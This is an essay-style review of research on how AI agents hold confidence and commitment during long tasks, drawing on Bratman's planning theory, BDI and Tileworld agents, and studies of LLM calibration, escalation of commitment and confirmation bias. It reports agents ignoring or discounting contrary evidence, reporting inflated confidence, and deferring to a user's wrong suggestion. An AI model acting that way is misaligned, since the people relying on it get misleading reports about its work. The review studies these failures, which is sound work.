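A more practical objection is that no real agent can take account of everything it sees. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of output in an hour, and it will misjudge some of them. But these mistakes don't have to bias its confidence in one direction. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", an imperfect thinker invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, and he has no reason to expect one error more than the other. His expected future credence therefore equals his present one, so he satisfies Reflection. An agent can also save effort by reviewing its evidence only at set points. Its credence will be out of date between reviews, but not predictably too high. Limited computing power doesn't excuse raising confidence whenever execution begins, because that is a predictable error in a known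 direction.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst raises a deeper objection. He argues that people can rationally foresee which way their opinions will shift if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it isn't obvious how to respond to it. For example, an agent looking for a fix will know what to think if it finds one. If it finds nothing, it may be unsure whether no fix exists or whether it searched badly, so it may be right to lower its confidence that one exists only a little. Its confidence could then rationally rise on average.

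If Dorst is right, the martingale property is not a strict test of rationality, and someone who finds a small violation should check how clear the evidence was. But his argument requires the agent to look at some evidence. Being told to begin provides no evidence, so it can't justify raising confidence from 50% to 80%.

### Whether language models follow the rule

If an agent's credences have the martingale property, their average over a large set of tasks stays about the same at every stage. This makes the property useful for testing agents, because researchers can check it without knowing the outcomes. The observers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues failed this test badly, since their average estimates fell during the attempts and jumped at the end.

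One weakness of the test is that an agent can start with the wrong credence and then update it correctly. The estimates in that study started far too high, so at least some of the fall may have been a sensible response to evidence. But a bad starting point can't explain the jump at the end, because it took the estimates further from the truth.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to study how models' opinions change as they reason. A model considered a forecasting question, a controversial opinion from an online debating forum or a decision about whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first one believed the claim at that point. The researchers then fitted a line,

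$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the credence before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A score of zero is what the martingale property predicts. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise further, relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

When models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if one credence is 50 points higher than another, its next change will be 5 points higher on average. This is the effect of a single step, so it can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no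 instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, at least as many scores were negative as positive, and none differed significantly from zero.

A positive score doesn't prove that reasoning made the models' opinions worse. Good reasoning would also produce one if it corrected first guesses that were too cautious, for example by moving 60% to 80% and 40% to 20%. But on the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the score was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04. This suggests much of the extra confidence was unjustified.

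Newer models seem to make the opposite mistake when results keep coming in. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing batches of experiments, for example by picking the ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. After each batch, the models saw the results and chose again. All five overreacted to the new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

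The models also overreacted when the researchers disguised the options as unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so bad initial ideas about chemistry can't fully explain the overreaction.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the Martingale Score. If the second model rates a belief too high at one step, its next rating will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. A simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule perfectly scored −0.035 because of such errors, and 0.002 after the researchers corrected for them. The flaw pushes scores down, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and their models may have been even more entrenched than they seemed.

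The two studies used different models and tasks, and the models' new thoughts also came from different sources. He and colleagues tested models that were mostly working through their own arguments, while Akke and colleagues gave models a stream of results. An executing agent works through its own arguments and also receives results. On Saturday it might become overconfident in its plan while thinking about the rejected rows, then lose too much confidence when the first fix fails. Neither error depends on whether the agent is planning or executing.

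A model's probabilities can also shift without any new information. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Its own answers contained no new information about the world, so on average they should not have moved its probabilities. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a model could also end up with different beliefs if it saw the same observations in a different order.

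*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) comes closest to showing that deciding itself raises a model's confidence. Models answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. When they could see their own first answer, they became more confident that it was right and less willing to change it, although seeing it gave them no relevant information. An agent that works from a full record of its actions can nearly always see its earlier choices, so this effect may occur throughout a task.

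Developers can reduce some of these shifts. Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities settled sooner if, before it began answering repeatedly, it was shown a few answers it had given separately. Penalizing drift during training also made models' probabilities more consistent without making their answers less accurate. To be well calibrated, an agent would still need to start from a realistic estimate, since one that said 90% throughout every task would be consistent even if it often failed.

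## Acting firmly on a plan without believing in it more

Our migration agent would have turned the job down if it had seen a 50% chance of success before starting. Once the job is underway, it can keep converting tables at those same odds without believing in the plan more than the evidence warrants.

Part of the reason an agent should continue at odds that wouldn't have justified starting is that it has less work left to do. Suppose success is worth 10 to the company and the whole job costs 6 in work. The job is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 60%. Once the agent has done half the work, finishing costs only 3, so it should continue if the chance is above 30%. Even an agent that recalculated every minute, with no attachment to its plan, would then keep converting tables at a 50% chance of success.

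A committed agent is disposed to carry out its plan without reconsidering the decision at every step. On the view this section examines, the agent's persistence should come from that disposition, so its confidence can still follow the evidence. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed most of the theory, and computer scientists soon built programs based on it.

### Intentions as plans

Many philosophers thought they could explain intentional action with beliefs and desires alone. Bratman (1992) illustrates this with someone who raises an arm to hail a cab. On this view, the person's intention is just a desire for a cab and a belief that raising an arm will get one, suitably connected to the arm's movement.

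Bratman thinks this leaves out planning. An intention for next weekend is a plan, and usually a partial one. On Friday the agent decides that it will migrate the database, but not how it will convert the odd date columns. The plan gives the agent that problem to solve next and rules out conflicting actions, such as a long backup job on the same server at 3 a.m. on Sunday. Other people can rely on the plan too, so the company can tell customers when the site will be down. The plan can do these things only if it is stable, meaning the agent doesn't reconsider it whenever something changes.

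Rethinking a plan is worthwhile when it saves more time, on average, than it takes. Suppose rethinking the migration takes 20 minutes and a better plan would save five hours. If there is a 2% chance of finding one, rethinking saves six minutes on average, so it isn't worth the time. After the database rejects the rows, the chance might be 20%, and rethinking would save an hour on average. But doing this calculation at every step would take much of the time the agent is trying to save. Bratman solves this problem by assessing habits instead of single occasions. An agent is reasonable in leaving a plan alone if it does so from a habit that serves it well overall, even if rethinking would have helped this time.

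Such a habit needs exceptions. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, report that Bratman tells planners to reconsider when relevant facts differ from what they expected when they made the plan. He also favours occasional reconsideration when the stakes are high and the planner has an easy opportunity to think calmly.

### Acceptance and its neighbours

A plan also rests on claims the agent isn't sure of. Acceptance means treating such a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, however confident the agent is in it. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another.

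One of his examples is a person planning a building project whose cost is uncertain. To decide whether to do the whole project at once, the planner takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range, but would guess a lower figure if offered a bet on the actual cost. The planner accepts the high figure without believing it. Acceptance is more pessimistic than belief in this case, so an agent that acts on accepted claims need not be optimistic.

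Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, quotes four contrasts that Bratman draws between belief and acceptance. Beliefs stay the same across contexts, aim at the truth, are not normally under our direct control, and should fit together into one picture. What we accept can vary with the context, respond to practical concerns, be a matter of choice, and conflict with what we accept elsewhere. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen also separated the two, treating acceptance as a mental act and belief as an involuntary disposition. If they are right, it makes sense to tell an agent to treat a claim as settled, but not to tell it to believe the claim.

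Acceptance also differs from pretence, although a rehearsal can look like either. Suppose the agent does a dry run of Sunday's switch and sends test orders as though the live site had already moved. The agent is only pretending as long as nothing outside the rehearsal depends on the site having moved. If it also cancels the old server on the assumption that the site has moved, it has accepted the claim, and the live site will go down because it still runs on that server.

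Acceptance is harder to distinguish from hope, because both can keep an agent working when success is unlikely. Suppose the switch destroys some orders, the backup is damaged, and the only recovery tool works one time in ten. The agent can reasonably run the tool and hope that it works. If it accepted that the tool would work, it would also tell the company that it needn't re-enter the orders from its emails. Morton and Paul think hope is easiest to justify when there are no good alternatives, as in a serious illness.

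Morton and Paul also object to acceptance, which they call a "two sets of books" approach because a person would answer "Will I succeed if I keep trying?" once for belief and once for action. In Bratman and Cohen's standard cases, the consequences of being wrong lead someone to accept something more cautious than they believe. For example, someone might believe that a two-storey ladder is sound but not take it for granted when climbing. Someone who persists for years while doubting success does the reverse, which Morton and Paul compare to accepting that a ladder is sound while believing it isn't.

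This is a good objection to accepting that one will succeed, but an agent can persist without accepting that. On Saturday it needs to accept only that it is carrying out the migration this weekend. It will then convert the next table but keep the old MySQL tables, which it could delete tonight if it accepted that the migration would succeed. It also needs only one estimate of its chances, because "we are carrying on" is a decision and "I put the chance at 50%" is an estimate.

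### Keeping a commitment against the evidence

In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, Buchak (2017) argues that it is sometimes rational to stick to a decision despite new evidence against it, while fully adjusting one's probabilities to reflect that evidence. She defines "faith" as the willingness to take a risk on a claim, religious or not, without first looking for more evidence, and to follow through if counter-evidence arrives.

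In her example, Mary is choosing a business partner. Andy is worth 9 to her if he is innocent of fraud and −1 if he is guilty, while Bob is worth 7 for certain. Mary is 90% sure Andy is innocent. Investigators will soon report, and there is a 12% chance they will find him guilty. Because they can be wrong, a guilty finding would still leave her 83% sure he is innocent.

Mary is also risk-averse in the sense Buchak defines. Ordinary expected value is the value of the worst outcome plus the possible improvement times its probability $p$. Mary instead multiplies the improvement by $p^2$, which gives bad outcomes more weight. Choosing Andy is therefore worth $-1 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 7.1$ to her. The table shows the value of each of her options under both rules.

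| Option | Mary's valuation | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Andy, whatever the report finds | 7.10 | 8.00 |
| Andy, but switch to Bob if the report finds him guilty | 7.05 | 7.96 |
| Bob from the start | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Andy, judged after a guilty finding | 5.94 | 7.33 |

Before the report, Mary's best plan is to stay with Andy whatever it finds. If it finds him guilty, she will want to switch, since staying with Andy is then worth 5.94 to her and Bob is worth 7. A commitment would keep her to the original plan. Buchak thinks neither the earlier nor the later judgement is better in general, because the report might be misleading, so she regards keeping the commitment as reasonable but not compulsory.

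The argument depends on Mary's attitude to risk. The right-hand column contains no conflict, because someone who uses ordinary expected value prefers Andy both before and after a guilty finding. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates correctly and maximises expected value. Such an agent has no reason to commit in advance to ignoring free evidence, though it may still save time by not reconsidering. But a developer might well want an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that agent could drop good plans because of weak evidence.

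According to Buchak, commitment makes a difference only when the possible counter-evidence is strong enough to change the decision but not strong enough to settle the question. Mary should leave Andy if she gets conclusive proof of fraud, and her commitment also weakens if she learns something she never thought she might. Morton and Paul reply that people starting a long project often can't foresee the risks well enough to allow for them in advance, and that someone who avoids feedback can't improve. The objection about feedback is less of a problem than it seems, because Buchak allows people to gather evidence for purposes other than deciding whether to go on, so an agent could read every test result in order to fix the migration. The objection about unforeseen risks stands, and it applies to the rejected rows if nobody had imagined that kind of failure.

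### Demanding more evidence before giving up

Morton and Paul let commitment influence belief itself. They observe that people often abandon a difficult goal because they have lost confidence, without wanting it any less. They then argue as follows:

1. Many worthwhile goals are open only to people who can stay committed while their prospects look poor.
2. The evidence about a long and difficult project often permits more than one rational conclusion.
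3. Where it does, people may use practical considerations to choose how much evidence they require before changing their minds.

A person who commits to a goal should then require stronger evidence before concluding that she will fail. A student still choosing a subject can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has chosen physics, one bad exam should not be enough to convince her that she will fail at it.

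She studies differently because of the exam and keeps it in mind in case more bad results follow. If they do, her confidence eventually drops sharply. Commitment also doesn't change what earlier evidence means. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect a world-class running career just because they have resolved to have one.

Morton and Paul don't recommend this for everyone. They cite an account of Princeton students in a difficult chemistry course, some of whom refused advice to drop it and got grades that endangered their chances of getting into medical school. They suggest that when failure would do this much harm, people may do better to stay sensitive to bad news after committing to a plan.

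*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), one of several replies to *Grit*, argues that *Grit* neglects the role of freedom and so has trouble connecting how people deliberate before they commit with how they deliberate afterwards. This is a practical difficulty for an AI agent. If the agent would reject a plan after one bad test on Friday, before committing to it, but would need four to doubt it on Saturday, after committing, it is unclear which standard the company should use when it asks for an estimate.

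The second premise is also weaker for AI agents than for people. A novelist has one career, and other novelists' failures are only limited evidence about how it will go. A developer can run an agent on thousands of similar tasks and count how many succeed after each kind of setback, which leaves much less room for two different estimates to both be reasonable. Morton and Paul also prefer to state their view in terms of outright belief, and they don't work out the details for credences, which are what we ask of agents.

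Their view can also lead to the same behaviour as a rule about acting. Take the earlier example of an agent that starts 50% sure that its approach is workable, and suppose four fixes fail. The failures should lower its confidence to 41%, 33%, 26% and then 19%. One agent keeps reporting 50% until the evidence supports less than 20%, then drops to 19% and stops. Another reports every figure as it falls but has a rule to continue until its confidence is below 20%. Both stop after the fourth failure, but after the third, the first agent tells the company 50% and the second tells it 26%.

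The first arrangement may be the only one that works for people, since Morton and Paul think that even temporarily believing that they are unlikely to succeed can make carrying on seem futile. It is unknown whether language models have this weakness.

### Believing that one will do what is hard

Marušić gives commitment the largest role in belief. His example is someone who decides to quit smoking and has read that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten. Three claims seem true, but they conflict:

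1. We should not believe something when our evidence makes it likely to be false.
2. A decision is serious only if we believe we will do what we have decided to do.
3. We can seriously decide to do things that we will probably fail to do.

Marušić rejects the first claim for actions that are up to us. In his view, a smoker who treats quitting as something to predict is making a mistake, because quitting is the smoker's decision. A smoker with good reason to quit should decide to quit and believe they will, although their doctor should still base any prediction on the statistics.

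Marušić says an action is up to us if the only way we can fail is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking passes this test, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can try as hard as possible and lose to better ones. The migration doesn't pass either, because the agent can keep trying all weekend and still fail if the data are corrupt. At most, his argument allows the agent to believe that it won't quit early. Morton and Paul make a similar objection about people, who often take on a long project without knowing whether effort will be enough.

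An agent's belief that it won't give up on a job is a poor forecast to report. A company asking how a weekend job is likely to go needs a prediction based on past results, just as a doctor does when judging whether a smoker will manage to quit. If the model abandons one long job in five, the company should know that, however firmly the agent has decided to continue.

Marušić also argues that accepting something for planning purposes isn't enough to sincerely promise it. Suppose you invite Caitlin to dinner and think she probably won't come. You accept for planning purposes that she will, so you set a place and cook enough food. You still couldn't sincerely promise your son, who adores her, that she will be there.

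That seems right, so an agent with a 50% credence has a reason not to promise a working database. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise to try instead. Marušić thinks such a promise is empty unless it commits us to keep trying, and that when an action is up to us, promising to keep trying amounts to promising the action itself. But whether the migration succeeds isn't up to the agent, so a promise to try can be substantial. The agent could promise to attempt four fixes, keep the old tables and report by noon on Sunday.

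### Programs with a filter and an override

Bratman worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack to turn the theory of plans into a design for a program. Their paper, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), starts from the fact that an agent has limited time to think and that the world changes while it thinks.

In their architecture, the agent stores its plans separately from its beliefs and desires. One component generates options for filling in the existing plan, and another generates options when it detects unforeseen opportunities. A filter then screens out options that are incompatible with the plan. During deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other.

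A filter alone would make the agent dangerously inflexible, so a second mechanism, the override, checks the same options for signs of a serious problem or a large opportunity. If it finds one, the agent deliberates about the option even though it conflicts with the plan.

Suppose on Saturday our agent finds an article recommending a different database system. Switching would conflict with the plan, so the filter discards the idea and the agent spends no time comparing the two systems. Then a monitoring tool warns that the disk on the new server is failing. Moving to another server would also conflict with the plan, but a failing disk triggers the override, so the agent stops to think.

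If the override is very sensitive, the agent will be what Bratman, Israel and Pollack call cautious, and will spend much of Saturday deliberating about alternatives that it then rejects. If it is insensitive, the agent will be bold, and will sometimes pass over an alternative that it would have chosen had it thought about it. No setting is right every time, so a designer has to look for one that does well on average, as Bratman does with habits.

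Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this approach into a formal theory of belief-desire-intention agents. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they described three kinds of commitment, which differ in when the agent drops an intention.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until it believes that ... |
|---|---|
| Blind | it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it has succeeded, or success is impossible |
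| Open-minded | it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal |

If the new system turns out to be unable to store data the shop needs, a blindly committed agent will keep converting tables, and a single-minded one will stop. If the company writes that it has sold the shop and no longer wants the migration, the single-minded agent will carry on, because the migration is still possible. The open-minded agent will stop, as long as it drops the goal when the company does.

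These definitions treat belief as all or nothing. A single-minded agent that gives success a 1% chance doesn't believe success is impossible, so it continues. Developers who want more sensible behavior have to add a threshold, such as the 30% in our example. If the agent's credence is inflated, it will fall below that threshold too late.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

David Kinny and Georgeff measured how much commitment is useful in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes. Holes appear at random, each with its own score, and disappear after a while. The agent earns a hole's score by reaching it before it disappears. Its effectiveness is the score it earns divided by the total score of all holes that appeared.

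The experimenters varied how many steps an agent carried out before it planned again. A bold agent finished its current plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. The experimenters also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how much time planning took.

All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. In slowly changing worlds, bold agents did well because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents could do better because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and ignored better ones that had opened. The longer planning took, the better bold agents did relative to cautious ones.

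A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent reconsiders every $k$ steps, each reconsideration costs as much as $c$ steps, and at each step there is a small chance $\lambda$ that the plan becomes useless. The agent then wastes about $k/2$ steps before it notices. The average cost per step is

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{\lambda k}{2},$$

which is lowest when $k = \sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. If reconsidering costs two steps and plans fail at a rate of 1% per step, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should do so every 10, and if reconsidering costs four times as much, every 40.

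Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned when particular events occurred, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. These bold but responsive agents did better than agents that simply stuck to their plans. This supports having an override, because an agent that notices the right events doesn't have to reconsider on a timetable.

The experiments also bear on the case for optimism, because they show that persistence can be useful even when an agent is no more confident of success. Kinny and Georgeff made agents more or less persistent by changing a number in their programs, and this sometimes made the agents more effective without changing what they believed about their chances of reaching a hole. Tileworld is very simple, and an agent there loses little by walking to the wrong place, so the results don't show how bold an agent should be when it controls a live database.

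### When language-model agents should replan

Many language-model agents reason about what to do before every action, which makes them cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Davide Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action used a lot of computation and made agents worse at long tasks, while never planning also limited their performance. Agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better.

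A Tileworld agent loses only time when it replans too often. With a language model, each new plan may also differ from the last for no good reason. An agent that plans at every step can therefore set out in one direction and then turn back without having learned anything. Sticking to a plan helps these agents in a way that it would not help a perfectly consistent planner.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained a model to choose when to plan. They first fine-tuned it on examples with plans at varying points, then used reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The trained agents learned from less experience and reached more complex goals than the alternatives. They also did better when following plans written by people than on their own.

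The best replanning interval for a current coding agent is probably different, because the models in these experiments are old and mistakes matter less in a survival game than with a company's orders. Replanning is also narrower than reconsideration. An agent that replans on Saturday may only look for another way to convert the dates, without considering whether the company should still go ahead on Sunday. It may need to replan every few minutes but reconsider whether to go ahead only after something important changes.

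### Can a model sound committed and still report honest odds?

In a Tileworld agent, commitment and belief are separate parts of the program. But a language model uses the same network to produce its actions, tone and stated probabilities, so training that changes one may change the others.

Choosing a plan can change how confident an agent is in it. As we saw, models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it. Training on people's preferences can also damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and noticeably worse afterwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tended to favour answers that stated high confidence, whether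 or not the answers were good. Rewarding an agent for sounding determined could easily inflate its confidence estimates too.

Developers can counter this inflation by also rewarding well-calibrated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to give a confidence figure with each answer, and added a Brier score for that figure to the usual reward for correct answers. This made the models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, whereas ordinary training made calibration worse. The researchers studied questions with definite answers, so nobody yet knows how well this works for an agent that has also learned to persist through repeated setbacks.

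To test this directly, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for stopping after two failed fixes and the other for continuing through six. The researcher would then give both copies the same record of a job after two failures and have each estimate the probability that the approach can work at all. If the evidence supports 33% and both estimates are about 33%, the persistent copy has learned to keep going without becoming more confident. If its estimate is 50%, the training has also raised its confidence.

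The wording of the question matters because the copies should disagree if the researcher asks how likely the agent is to succeed. The copy that is about to stop has no chance. With the odds from the earlier example, the one that will make four more attempts has a chance of about 25%, because its persistence is evidence about what will happen. A company comparing a bold agent with a cautious one could easily mistake this difference for overconfidence.

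## How people and AI agents treat contrary evidence after committing

So far our migration agent has learned of its setbacks without any effort. The new database rejects several thousand rows, and the agent's credence falls. But the rejected rows are only the start of the evidence. The agent still has to find out how bad the problem is and decide what to do about it, and it can fail in four ways:

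1. It doesn't look. It assumes the date format is to blame, writes a fix, and never checks whether anything else is wrong with the rows.
2. It looks but doesn't open what it finds. A search turns up an error log, and the agent carries on without reading it.
3. It reads the log and discounts it. The log lists 400 orders with no date at all, and the agent decides they are probably test data.
4. It accepts that the fix can't work, and runs it again anyway.

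A company that only asked the agent for its confidence would catch, at most, the third failure. In the first two, the agent's confidence may be reasonable given the little it has read, and in the fourth its confidence may be accurate.

### People who have already decided

The deliberative exercise, in which people list the pros and cons of a change, seems to work only on people who are still undecided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) gave a similar exercise to people who had already settled on a goal. According to Gollwitzer and Keller, these people became more committed to the goal than before and planned for it more intensively. They were also 3.5 times more likely to visit a website with information on how to reach it. Nenkov and Gollwitzer called this reaction postdecisional defensiveness, because people had used the exercise to justify their decision. Undecided people became less inclined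 to pursue a goal after weighing it up.

The summary describes people's commitment but not their stated probabilities, so they may not have become more confident of success. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling an agent to list the pros and cons of continuing, halfway through a job, will keep it realistic.

Setbacks can make people reconsider a decision even when asking them to reconsider would only strengthen their commitment to it. Brandstätter, Herrmann and Schüler (2013) use the term "action crisis" for the conflict people feel when they still value a goal but are making poor progress and start to wonder again whether to continue. Herrmann and Brandstätter (2015) followed more than 200 first-year students at a Swiss university for 18 months. Students with a more severe action crisis at the start completed fewer courses in their first year and gave up sooner. The desirability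 and feasibility of the goals did not significantly predict who would give up.

Gollwitzer and Keller think the two findings differ because an experimenter prompted people to think again in one case, while their own failing efforts prompted them in the other. Researchers did not assign students to have a crisis, though, so those in crisis may have left because of other problems.

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested or decided. Staw (1976) had people play a financial executive who put research money into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided a second sum between the two. The main result, as summarised in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), was that people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first decision themselves and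 it had turned out badly.

Investing in a struggling division isn't always a mistake, since it may need the money more. Comparing people who made the first decision with people who inherited it is therefore more informative than looking at the amounts they invested. People who chose a division may also have believed in it more from the start, but that belief should have raised their investments after good results too.

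Pilots face a similar choice with little time to decide. A crew makes a plan continuation error when it sticks to its original plan even though conditions no longer suit that plan. A common example is landing from an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up by a certain height. Airlines normally require the crew to break off such an approach and go around for another try. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

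The instruments show speed and height, so pilots who continue an unstable approach rarely do so because they can't find the evidence against it. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots repeatedly see that they can continue without harm. They may discount the risk for that reason, or they may know they are outside the limits and land anyway.

### Models that decide about investments

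Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in four studies with 6,500 trials in total. In the first, the model had $20 million to divide after one division had received an earlier investment of $10 million. If that division was doing badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million when the model had chosen it and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. If the division was doing well, it got about $14 million either way. The amount depended mostly on the division's performance, and being responsible for a bad choice slightly reduced it, which is the opposite of Staw's finding.

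In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When that investment did badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in the same division, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2% of trials. When the two decided jointly as peers, they escalated in 99.2%. However, some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money going to one of the divisions as 46% in the first condition and 99% in the second, but 49% overall, which is impossible with two groups of nearly equal size. Those two shares match the escalation rates, so they may have been copied into the wrong column. Someone should repeat the study before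 anyone concludes that agents who work as equals almost always escalate.

In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the executive was going through a divorce and paying a child's college tuition. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97% of trials.

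The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so we don't know which of them mattered. An executive with options tied to a division also has a selfish reason to fund it, however much has already been spent. The model may have been realistically imitating such a person. A prompt that casts a coding agent as the proud architect of the new database might have a similar effect, even though the agent has no stock options.

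Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read short cases about whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about money already spent. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the case was a textbook one or newly invented, and whether the model had an agreeable, disagreeable or unspecified personality. Each of the twelve combinations had 160 responses per condition. In nine, the sentence made no difference, and in the other three it changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points. The comparable effect in humans is about 35 points.

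However, the cases also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, so a model only had to repeat that conclusion. Bose's experiment shows that a mention of past spending doesn't override a clear statement that the project is failing, but agents usually have to work out for themselves whether a project is failing.

### Agents that don't look

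In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason tested how people look for evidence against their own ideas. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to work it out. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, any three increasing numbers. The six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

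Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model configurations on a version of this game in *Failing to Falsify*. On each turn the model stated its guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple followed the rule. Most models mainly proposed triples that fitted their guess. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, tried about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about two such triples for every three that fitted, and found the rule in 73%. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to make its next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect, its success rate rose to 61%.

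Instructions to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six configurations that reasoned before answering. The five configurations that answered directly benefited less, and one of the two instructions lowered their average.

Testing a case that fits your guess can still show that the guess is wrong. If you guess "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits your guess but breaks the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they mostly used broad rules, for which such tests seldom help.

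Agents on longer tasks can also keep a plan for months without checking it. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes two failed runs in a simulated company. An agent using Qwen3.5-397B made an optimistic plan at the start without looking at the company's records. It supported the plan with repeated forecasts for two years and put off raising money until the cash had nearly run out. GPT-5.4 explored the company once, never returned to its analysis and worked from increasingly old data. The Qwen run shows that an agent can use its tools constantly and still not look for evidence against its plan, but the researchers chose both runs to illustrate failure, so we can't tell how common such behaviour is.

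*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) proposes a way to detect when an agent has settled on one reading of a task, which is to run the task several times and compare the model's internal activations at the same step. If the activations have become very similar across runs, the model may have settled. That would be a bad sign only if the reading were wrong or still open to doubt, since a task with one sensible reading should also produce similar activations.

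### Following evidence from search to answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded where agents lost track of evidence. They built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and gave ten models one tool to search the documents and another to open them. Because the researchers had written everything, they knew which documents supported the right answer.

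In one experiment the agent had to name the author of a fictional work. Firsthand records from the time supported the right author, and later records named the wrong one. In some trials the user also suggested the wrong author: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models the researchers could analyse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

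The table shows how much the wrong suggestion reduced each affected model's accuracy, and how much less often the model found and opened documents supporting the right answer. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in finding the evidence | Fall in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
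| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the evidence. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so including the name was enough to bring up documents about the wrong person. Luna may therefore have searched clumsily, without any preference for the user's answer.

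Qwen3-Next still found the evidence in 66% of trials but opened it in only about 26%. The last three models opened it almost as often as before but got more answers wrong. Even after opening a document that supported the right author, MiniMax gave the wrong name in about 45% of trials, up from 23% without the suggestion.

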